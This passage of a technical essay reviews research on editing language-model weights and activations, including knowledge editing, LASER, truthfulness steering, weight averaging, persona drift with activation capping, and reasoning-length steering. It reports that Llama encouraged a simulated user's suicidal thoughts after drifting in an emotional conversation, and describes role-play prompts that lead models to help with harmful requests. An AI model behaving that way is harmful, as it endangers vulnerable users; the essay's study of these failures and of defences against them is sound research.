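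Gu and colleagues think the weights change too much. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the table had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size, and after 15 edits 73% had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and discards the rest. The model kept over 94% of its success with the new facts. It also kept more of its general ability than with the full edits on most tasks, though not clearly on sentiment analysis. Many of the original changes to the weights were therefore unnecessary for storing the facts.

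### Related facts that don't change

An edit can also change too little. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's city from Paris to Miami, the model should also update the league he plays in and the country he lives in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects and test for them in six ways. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The first four answers below should then change, and the last two should stay the same.

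- Who is Carminowe's sibling?
- What is the profession of Prince's sibling?
- Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (that is, of Prince)?
- Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name)?
- Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe?
- Who is Prince's mother?

The team counted only successful edits and questions whose supporting facts the model could recall before the edit, but ROME, MEMIT and an older method still averaged only between 38% and 66%. Their results were nearly always correct for alternative names but varied widely on other questions. On the first kind of question, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more related facts to update.

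Prompting worked better than editing the weights. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 29 points higher on average than it did with ROME. The model could evidently draw many of the right conclusions, but ROME didn't get it to do so. In a sample of ROME's failures with this model, only 20.5% of the answers were the old ones. The model declined to answer in 45% of cases and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%. Most failures were therefore disruptions rather than old answers that the edit had left unchanged.

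Training would seldom produce such an isolated change. An article about Messi's transfer is likely to also mention the league and the city, so training on it would adjust several facts together. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

### Edits that avoid existing knowledge

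MEMIT balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed avoiding this tradeoff by allowing only changes that don't affect the old facts.

Suppose keys have three numbers, and the facts to protect have the keys (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Both have a zero in third place, so a change to the table that responds only to the third number leaves their values exactly as they were, no matter how large it is. A new fact has the key k = (1, 1, 2). AlphaEdit removes the part of this key that the protected keys also use, which leaves (0, 0, 2). This step is called a projection. The editor can then use

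change to W = (v − Wk)(0, 0, 2)ᵀ / 4

The product of the new key with (0, 0, 2) is 4, so its value shifts by the whole gap. The product is zero for both protected keys, so their values don't change. The directions that the protected keys don't use make up their null space. These are like the direction of zero curvature, where an edit brings its full gain with no downside. If a third protected key had used the third number, as (0, 1, 1) does, there would have been no unused direction left, and the projection would have reduced the edit to zero.

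Real keys have thousands of numbers, and hardly any direction is unused. Fang and colleagues took 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, measured how strongly their keys use each direction, and treated every direction below a small threshold as free. They also added terms that protect earlier edits and keep the change small. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only the sampled facts.

They inserted 2,000 false facts into Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time.

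| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| New answer preferred, rephrased prompt | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Correct answer preferred, similar subjects | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

On six tests of general language ability, the model scored as well after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as it had before editing, while competing methods had reduced its scores to near zero by 2,000 edits. Its score on facts about subjects similar to the edited ones still fell by more than 21 points with AlphaEdit, so the method's protection of 100,000 sampled facts extended only partly to these related facts.

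### Longer sequences and stricter tests

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
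| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models did about as well as a coin flip. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may have filled up, which would be a natural limit for the method. But GPT-J apparently recovered after another 5,000 edits, which shouldn't happen if the directions were full. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation, and the earlier drop could be such a fault too.

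The decline in Llama 3 8B's general abilities doesn't depend on those scores. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to distinguish harmless requests from ones it should refuse also worsened sharply after about 5,000 edits.

The results on other models were mixed. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5 3B preferred the new answer 99.8% of the time, and its score for similar subjects fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. Gemma 2 2B preferred the new answer only 45.3% of the time, possibly because it rescales the layer's output after the edited table, which makes the correction the wrong size. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3. But even before the edits, that model scored close to 50% on all three CounterFact measures and only 2% to 3% on a second dataset, so something other than the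 editing may have been wrong. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

Suresh and Hariharan also noticed that the edited models wrote incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits, when the other scores looked excellent. Fixing a fault in the code for generating text helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. They couldn't determine whether another fault in the code or the edits themselves caused the remaining incoherence. Comparing the probabilities of two answers can't settle this, because a model can give "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle" and still be unable to write a sentence about either.

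Even a single edit often works less well than the usual tests suggest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared these tests with an evaluation closer to real use. On a question-answering dataset called QAEdit, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% on the usual tests to 58.5% on the more realistic one, and MEMIT's fell from 92.9% to 55.2%. Gupta and colleagues had earlier found that when they edited facts in the form of questions, about 70% of the successful edits failed once the model had to complete a sentence. One model gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth, then completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

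### How much of the damage was necessary

GPT-J collapsed after MEMIT inserted about 1,400 facts one at a time, but it still produced fluent text after MEMIT inserted 10,000 in a single batch. Evidently the model had room for the facts, and the repeated editing did the harm. The comparison is imperfect, because the batch experiment didn't test abilities such as reasoning, and Gu and colleagues found that larger batches usually lowered general performance in other models. But inserting the same number of false facts into Llama 3 8B did far less damage with AlphaEdit, a more careful method, than with MEMIT. Most of the measured harm therefore comes from crude methods and gives little reason to think that storing new facts must make a model worse.

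Someone who updates a fact can usually explain why training missed it, but that explanation doesn't cover the edit's other effects. A ROME edit also changes the values of many other subjects, and nobody has a reason to think those changes are improvements. Training had many chances to make them and didn't, so we should expect them to do harm on balance. RECT and AlphaEdit both help by removing some of these extra changes.

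The tables that the method edits can hold only a limited number of facts exactly. If each key has n numbers, then exact values for n independent keys determine the whole table, and any further fact must disturb an old one. But ordinary training can spread new facts over all the weights, so a failure after 5,000 edits to a few layers doesn't show that the whole model is full.

The losses on similar subjects are the best candidate for a necessary trade-off. If two landmarks in Seattle have similar keys, whatever the model learns about one carries over to the other. This helps when the new information is typical of its kind but hurts when it is an exception, such as a Space Needle in Paris. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues observed this tension with MEMIT for some kinds of fact, including which sport an athlete plays. Edits that carried over better to rephrased prompts also tended to affect other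 subjects. Still, the small loss in Qwen2.5 3B suggests that even these losses can be kept small.

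## Experiments in which an edit improved the model at little measured cost

Some weight edits have made models more accurate, including edits that only delete components. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, nearly doubled GPT-J's accuracy on a test of facts by discarding 99% of the components in one weight matrix. Training could have shrunk those components to zero, so we need to know why it didn't.

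### LASER

The method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), relies on a standard result from linear algebra. Any table of weights is a sum of rank-one tables, like the one that ROME adds:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length 1. The first component multiplies the input's extent along v₁ by s₁ and outputs the result along u₁. The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are called singular values and are ordered from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the components with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. For example, if s₁ is 10 and s₂ is 1, an input that extends 2 units along v₁ and 3 along v₂ produces 20 units along u₁ and 3 along u₂. Deleting the second component leaves only the 20 units along u₁.

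For each task, Sharma and colleagues tried deleting different shares of the components from two tables in every layer. They chose the version that was most accurate on 20% of the questions and tested it on the other 80%.

| Task | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
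| Judging claims true or false (FEVER) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| Questions with longer answers (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Judging answers true or false (TruthfulQA) | 54.9% | 55.6% | 50.5% | 56.2% |

Some of these gains may not reflect better knowledge. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. A model that called every answer false would score about 56.2%, the same as Llama 2's score after the edit. This can't explain the gain in recalling facts, because those questions have no fixed list of answers.

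Sharma and colleagues found that the facts GPT-J got right only after the edit were mostly ones that seldom appeared in its training text. Before the edit, the model had usually answered these with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small components instead, the model produced either common words or an incorrect answer of the right kind. They suggest that the small components hold conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word, and that deleting these components removes noise. They leave open why training would accumulate such noise.

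The deleted components did help the model predict text, however. With LASER applied, GPT-J's perplexity on text like its training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase of about 0.04 in the loss. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that, in some of the same types of weight matrix, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values harmed text prediction more than removing a tenth from the middle.

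### Why training kept the deleted components

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) reports that Pythia-1B, a small model trained on web text, gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9% as the next word after "Madrid is located in". After LASER, the probabilities were 2.7% and 30.0%. However, "the" is also a good continuation. The unedited model went on to write that Madrid is located in the north of Spain. Madrid is in the center, but the model did name the country, which a test that scores only the next word would miss.

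Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer model. They trained it on sequences in which earlier text revealed the right next token, but a fixed generic token took its place half the time. The model learned to predict the generic token about half the time, matching the training data. When they removed the part of the second layer that processes each token separately, the model gave the right token a probability of about 98%. Training would not have made this change, and comparing the loss of the two versions shows why.

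| Version | Probability of the right token | Loss on the training sequences | Loss without generic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Edited model | 98% | At least 1.97 | 0.02 |

LASER's gains on factual questions seem to reflect different aims. Training rewarded good predictions of ordinary text, in which "the" often comes next, while the editor wants the answer immediately. The editor can also name the effect that training penalized, worse prediction of ordinary text, and may well accept it. But Chen and colleagues point out that a better prompt could do the same job, since the unedited model predicts "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of".

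If LASER mainly makes up for an unclear prompt, it should help less as the prompt gets clearer. On grade-school mathematics, it raised Phi-3's score from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the usual eight examples, it lowered the score slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. It raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by one point with one example and lowered it by 2.7 points with eight.

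Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, a follow-up co-written by Sharma, also attribute the gains largely to the format of questions and answers. They found that 100 examples were often enough to choose an edit, but the choice could be unstable. On a test of reasoning about what people know, GPT-J scored 38.3% when they chose the edit using the first 20% of the questions, and 62.6% when they used 100 random questions from that 20%.

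The model may have reached even the higher score without any reasoning. Each question has two possible answers, and the unedited model scored 37.1% while the best edited version scored 62.9%. The scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave one answer to every question before the edit and the other afterward. RoBERTa, an older and quite different model, also scored 37.1% unedited, which makes this explanation more likely.

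LASER also did not produce one generally better model. The best edit to GPT-J was in layer 27 for recalling facts, layer 14 for identifying gender and layer 7 for TruthfulQA. Apart from the perplexity measurements, Sharma and colleagues did not report how an edit chosen for one task affected performance on the others.

### Removing layers and attention heads

Larger deletions can also help on particular tasks. *TELL-TALE* (2025) describes removing whole layers from models such as Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 to 1,500 examples to choose the layers for each task. It reports gains of 23% to 51% on two mathematics benchmarks. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) reports similar task-specific gains in models that process both images and text.

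In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) removed attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each, removing at most three heads out of 576 or more. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some of the smaller gains could be luck. In programming, for instance, SmolLM3 solved eight more problems out of 500.

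They also proved that such gains can arise in a simple model even when training has worked perfectly. Suppose two equally common tasks share an input. The right output for task A ignores the input, and the right output for task B includes twice its value. A model that has to treat the input the same way in both tasks does best by including its value once.

| | Multiple of the input used | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Average |
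|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After removing the head | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the head that carries this input makes the model perfect at A but doubles its average error. The model becomes perfect at A only if that head carries nothing else that A needs. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, with small random starting weights, gradient descent concentrates each input in a single head. In their three-head model, the shared input is the only input in its head with probability 4/9.

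As with the legal texts and programs, someone who tested only A would miss the damage to B. Nguyen and colleagues tested each removal in the real models on the task they had chosen it for, so the experiments don't show whether other tasks got worse. They say their theorem is one possible explanation and may not be the right one for real models.

### Inference-time intervention

A model can represent whether a statement is true and still write a false one. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA 7B to distinguish true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, which the team put at about 40 percentage points above the accuracy of the model's own answers. This gap somewhat overstates the difference, because a probe would be right half the time by guessing, an advantage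 the model doesn't have when it writes freely.

Predicting human text gives a model reasons both to represent the truth and to repeat errors. Suppose that 60% of the texts that mention swallowed watermelon seeds claim they grow in the stomach, and that the context gives no clue which kind of text this is. A model that gives the myth a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67 at that point, while a more truthful model that gives it 10% has a loss of 1.42. Keeping track of which claims are true also helps prediction, because a medical reference work is less likely to repeat the myth than a joke is. We might therefore expect the gap between what a model represents as true and what it says. An editor who wants truthful answers has a different aim from training and can accept worse predictions of myths.

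To make the answers more truthful, Li and colleagues chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added a steering vector at each, computed in the usual way from true and false answers. As with other fixed vectors, they could store the whole edit in the model's biases, so training could have learned it. The table includes Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations. The third column multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment".

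| Model | True answers | True × informative | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| LLaMA 7B, steered | 49.1% | 43.5% | 2.48 |
| LLaMA 7B, further training | 47.1% | 36.1% | 2.10 |
| LLaMA 7B, worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | – |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% | 3.36 |

Random vectors had almost no effect on truthfulness, so the direction mattered. But the gains came with more evasion. In Vicuna, informative answers fell from about 93% to 84% (the third column divided by the second). Steering hardly changed how often LLaMA ranked a true answer first in a multiple-choice version of the test (25.7% before and 25.9% after).

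The rise in loss is harder to justify. An increase of 0.32 is five times the average that Raj measured on Wikipedia text, and Vicuna's increase of 0.73 doubles its perplexity. Common misconceptions make up a tiny part of web text, so a model that only stopped repeating them should predict the rest about as well as before. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from the editing method. Further training made the answers nearly as truthful without raising the loss, which supports this explanation, but it included training on web text and produced less informative answers.

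The best evidence for a real improvement comes from tests that weren't used to choose the vectors. With the same vectors and strength, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Avoiding misconceptions can't easily explain the gain on MMLU, which is a general exam. Li and colleagues think this gain is probably due in part to the similarity between MMLU's questions and TruthfulQA's. LLaMA had no special training in answering questions, so the vectors may have helped partly by pushing it to answer them. If so, lag would explain the gain, and we would expect a smaller one in a model that had more of this training.

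A later experiment partly fits that expectation. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, applied inference-time intervention and two other steering methods to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and to SmolLM3. Steering was far less effective on the versions trained to follow instructions. When it did introduce a concept, the text became less fluent and often repetitive. They tested topics and toxic language, not truthfulness, so their results are more relevant to the method than to the goal of making models truthful. They also warn that repetitive text can score well on perplexity because it is easy to predict.

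### Averaging the weights of several models

Developers often train a model several times from the same starting point with different settings, keep the best version and discard the others. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead combined the versions into one model by averaging each weight across them. They used 72 versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, which they had trained further to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection. They also measured accuracy on five related test sets, with sketches and other kinds of image that the further training had not covered.

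| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all 72 versions | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Average of selected versions | 81.03% | 50.75% |

To choose which versions to average, the team started with the one that was most accurate on held-out images. They then tried adding the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average's accuracy on those images didn't fall.

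A simple valley shows why averaging can help. Let the loss be ½(x² + y²), with its minimum at (0, 0). One run ends at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), so each has a loss of 0.5. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.25. With n such runs, each missing the minimum in a direction at right angles to the others, the average has a loss of 0.5/n. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two versions tended to help more when training had moved them in directions closer to right angles. But if two versions are in different valleys, their average may lie on the ridge between them, which is one reason to select versions instead of averaging them all.

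The limits of training explain this improvement well. A single run has no information about where other runs ended, so it can't cancel its errors against theirs. The average of the runs is still an ordinary setting of the weights, and a longer or better run might reach one just as good.

Developers of language models now also average copies of a model saved at different points in a single training run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways to weight the copies, and *Extra-Merge* (2026) treats the plain average of recent copies as the standard baseline. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers averaged its last six saved copies, giving more weight to later ones, as the final step before releasing the base model. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that established optimization methods already average successive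 weights.

Averaging thus began as an edit made after training and has become part of training. We should expect the same of any reliable improvement that takes few resources, because developers have as much reason to use it as anyone else. Someone who edits a released model may find that its developers have already made the improvement.

### What would count as a free improvement

Someone who tries enough edits will find one that looks good by luck. For each task, Nguyen and colleagues compared 741 ways to remove heads from SmolLM3: 576 single heads, then 45 pairs and 120 triples drawn from the ten best. If none of these removals had a real effect on accuracy, and each corrected about 20 of 2,000 answers and spoiled about 20 others, the net change would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about six answers. If the results were also independent, the best of the 741 would appear to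 gain about 20 answers, or one percentage point.

Tuning on the test questions can't explain the gains in the experiments with LASER and attention heads, because both tested the chosen edit on new questions. But new questions from the same benchmark have the same format and the same balance of answers, so an edit that only changes the model's default answer can still score better on them. Selective reporting is also hard to exclude, because researchers decide which models and tasks to write up, and an edit that helped nowhere would make a less interesting paper. Sharma and colleagues did report a task on which LASER gave GPT-J no gain.

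A convincing case for a free improvement would need more than a higher score on held-out questions. The editor should do the following.

1. Fix one edit, test it on tasks that had no part in choosing it, and report every result.
2. Compare it with a good prompt and with further training on the same examples. Where there are only a few possible answers, also compare it with always giving the same one.
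3. Measure the loss on ordinary text, long written answers and behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. Decide in advance how much harm would be acceptable, and collect enough data to rule out more.
4. Explain why training had not already made the change, in a way that predicts something else the editor can check.

The third step needs more data than many of these experiments used. If an edit corrects 2.5% of answers and makes another 2.5% wrong, the editor needs about 1,900 questions for the 95% confidence interval to exclude a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy. With 500 questions, the interval could exclude only a drop of about two points.

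Weight averaging comes closest to meeting this standard. It improved accuracy on several kinds of image not used in the selection. The explanation for this can be tested further. If averaging works by canceling the errors of separate runs, it should help less when each run ends nearer the minimum. But Wortsman and colleagues measured mainly classification accuracy, so they can't rule out side effects on how a language model treats its users. An unexplained edit that passed the first three steps could still be worth using, since Bostrom and colleagues allow a good record in actual use to override their suspicion.

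## Conditions that have changed since training

Changed conditions leave room for improvement, even for someone who could never match evolution's work. Bostrom and colleagues explain this with a comparison similar to putting winter tires on a car, which takes far less skill than designing the car. The editor should be able to name the specific change and say which way it moves the best tradeoff. For a language model, the change may be in what people ask of it or in the resources available when it runs.

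### Facts that changed after training

The training text of Llama 2 7B Chat ended in September 2022, when Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania. Josh Shapiro succeeded him in January 2023. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked the model who governed the state in 2024, and it named Wolf.

More training on the same text would have reinforced the model's outdated answer that Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania, because articles from his time in office call him the governor. An editor who replaces Wolf with Josh Shapiro can therefore fully explain why training hadn't done so. The edit makes the model worse at predicting old articles, but that doesn't matter to someone asking about the present. This is the clearest case of changed conditions, because the editor can date the change and doesn't have to guess what training rewarded. It is also a case of fundamental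 inability, since training had no information about the future.

Many outdated answers have a different cause. The same model named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, so the model's training text included well over a year of news about later coaches. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish lag from changed conditions by asking whether the trait would already have been better in the original environment. A more recent name would have been better even in September 2022, so changes after training did not cause this error.

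Errors like this may be common. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on who had most recently won or held various titles. Models that had only learned to continue text named the correct person as of the end of their training data for 4% of prompts, and a real but earlier holder for 81%. Training text comes from many years, so an older name is often a good prediction when the prompt doesn't indicate the date.

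Measurements in medicine are harder to interpret. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked 12 models about medical advice that experts had since reversed. All of them did very well on reversals from long before their training. On recent ones, accuracy was 61% for Qwen2.5 7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may also have been harder.

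*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found that eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of 512 medical questions whose answers had changed. But the models had only three verdicts to choose from, so guessing would have produced the outdated one about a third of the time. Most of the answers had also changed before 2023, when the models' training data ended. Older medical reviews appeared more often than newer ones in the training text of OLMo 2, the only model whose training text was open to inspection. That would explain some outdated answers without any change in conditions since training.

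A model can also know a new fact and not use it. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time when the question gave no date. Starting the question with a post-reform date raised this to as much as 100%. Rewriting thousands of addresses in such a model's weights would risk a lot of damage to add knowledge the model already has.

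### Drift in emotional conversations

People also use models for kinds of conversation that developers may not have emphasized in training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how such conversations change the usual character of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first looked for a direction in the activations that separates this character from others.

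1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a tutor, a bard or a ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role, using five different instructions.
2. Another model judged whether it had really taken on the role. The team averaged the activations over the answers that passed.
3. They also averaged the activations from answers to the same questions in the model's ordinary character, as a helpful assistant.
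4. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant.

The result is the Assistant Axis. The team also computed the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, and it was similar. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the other.

To measure drift, the team had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when helping with programming or writing. They moved much further from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

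Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a slow drift that builds up turn by turn. That may overstate the importance of the conversation's length. In Lu and colleagues' data, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A model apparently ends up far from its usual character mainly because of what the user has just said, although what users say also depends on how the conversation has gone.

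Distance from the assistant isn't always harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the model gave harmful answers more often when playing the demon.

Training didn't prevent the drift, perhaps because developers trained mostly on short, practical requests and people now bring their troubles to the model. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character, but they didn't examine the training data, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, training on long emotional conversations should reduce the drift. Alternatively, raters may have liked a model that plays along, in which case the editor's aims differ from theirs and the editor should expect some users to be disappointed.

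### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. If h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a chosen threshold, then

new activation = h + max(0, τ − h · v) × v

The product h · v measures how far the activation extends toward the assistant. If the product is below the threshold, the edit adds exactly enough of v to reach it; otherwise, the edit does nothing. The method therefore sets a floor, despite its name.

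In this example, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 5. The last column shows what happens if the editor always adds 2.4 times v instead.

| Original activation | Original reading | Reading after capping | Reading after adding a constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| (3, 1) | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both methods correct the second activation equally well, but the constant vector also pushes the first one, which needed no correction.

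The team tried different thresholds and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

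These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. The original prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time in the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% of them working. Lu and colleagues also picked the best settings using the same prompts and benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be luck. For emotional conversations, the only evidence is a few case studies. The team replayed the user's messages with capping in place, and the model suggested seeking support from other people. But a real user would have responded differently to the new answers.

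### Why a conditional edit should do less harm

Suppose that 5% of answers need a push of size 2, and that harm grows with the square of the push, as it does for small edits near a minimum. A constant vector does 4 units of harm to every answer. An edit that acts only when needed leaves the other 95% of answers unchanged, so it does an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units of harm, a twentieth as much.

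A conditional edit also has an advantage that doesn't depend on this arithmetic. An editor can confine it to unusual conversations, where training had less evidence to learn from, so the editor has some reason to expect an improvement. In ordinary use, training has had plenty of opportunity to find a good balance, and an editor who disturbs it will probably make things worse.

Activation capping is only partly such an edit. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of a collection of ordinary and role-playing answers, which was close to the average for ordinary answers. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the threshold and are pushed too. Those pushes are probably small, which would fit the lack of measured harm. But the team compared the capped models' benchmark scores with the unedited models' scores, not with scores from models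 steered by a constant vector, so we can't tell how much the condition helped.

An editor can't claim that training was unable to learn a cap, because many simple neural networks are built from units that compute max(0, something), and one such unit could compute the shortfall and add the right amount of v. The editor still has to explain why training hadn't learned it, and should look for a drawback where the cap is active, such as in creative writing. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved the models away from the assistant, so capping may make fiction blander, which none of the four benchmarks would detect.

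### Changed resources and the length of reasoning

Cheap computation is the counterpart of plentiful food. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token takes computation and time. If computation has become cheaper since training, the best length for that reasoning may have increased.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a vector that changes this balance. They recorded activations after a model had read a mathematics problem but before it began to reason. At every level of difficulty above the easiest, the average activation differed from the average for the easiest problems in almost the same direction. A linear formula predicted the length of the reasoning from these activations, with a correlation above 0.8. Adding the vector made the reasoning longer, mainly by making the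 token that ends it less probable, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with moderate steering toward longer reasoning. The first four models had learned to reason by training on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
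| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | +0.5 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | +0.4 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +0.6 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| QwQ-32B | +0.1 | +1.3 | 0.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain amounts to fewer than two problems. On the two larger tests, every gain is below one point. Stronger steering did not improve accuracy further and sometimes lowered it, while shortening the reasoning generally lowered it. The models therefore seem to have been reasoning at close to the length where accuracy levels off, and using extra computation to lengthen the reasoning improves accuracy very little.

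Other experiments gave less consistent results. According to *ThinkEdit* (2025), steering toward longer reasoning on grade-school problems raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 10% but lowered that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about as much. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on the same benchmark whether steering lengthened or shortened its reasoning. Averages can also hide failures in longer reasoning. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) counts failed attempts separately because steering toward verbosity can cause more of them and they can be unusually long. Discarding them would make long reasoning look better than it is.

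Edits that save computation look more promising than edits that use more of it. Sheng and colleagues greatly reduced the number of reasoning tokens on general knowledge questions and the easiest mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. If training rewarded correct answers but didn't penalize the number of tokens, it put little pressure on the model to be brief. An editor who pays for those tokens therefore has a reason to reduce them that wasn't reflected in training, whether or not computation has become cheaper.

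How much accuracy a model loses may depend more on how its reasoning is shortened than on how much. *The Halt Vector* (2026) describes training a small addition to a model's weights to reproduce the effect of a vector that ends the reasoning sooner. The unedited model solved 81.2% of 24 problems chosen as suitable for shortening. One version used 25% fewer reasoning tokens and scored 79.2%, and another used 11% fewer and scored 83.3%. Each score differs from the unedited model's by half a problem, so neither difference means much. But a version that changed more parts of each layer used 20% fewer tokens and scored 69.8%.

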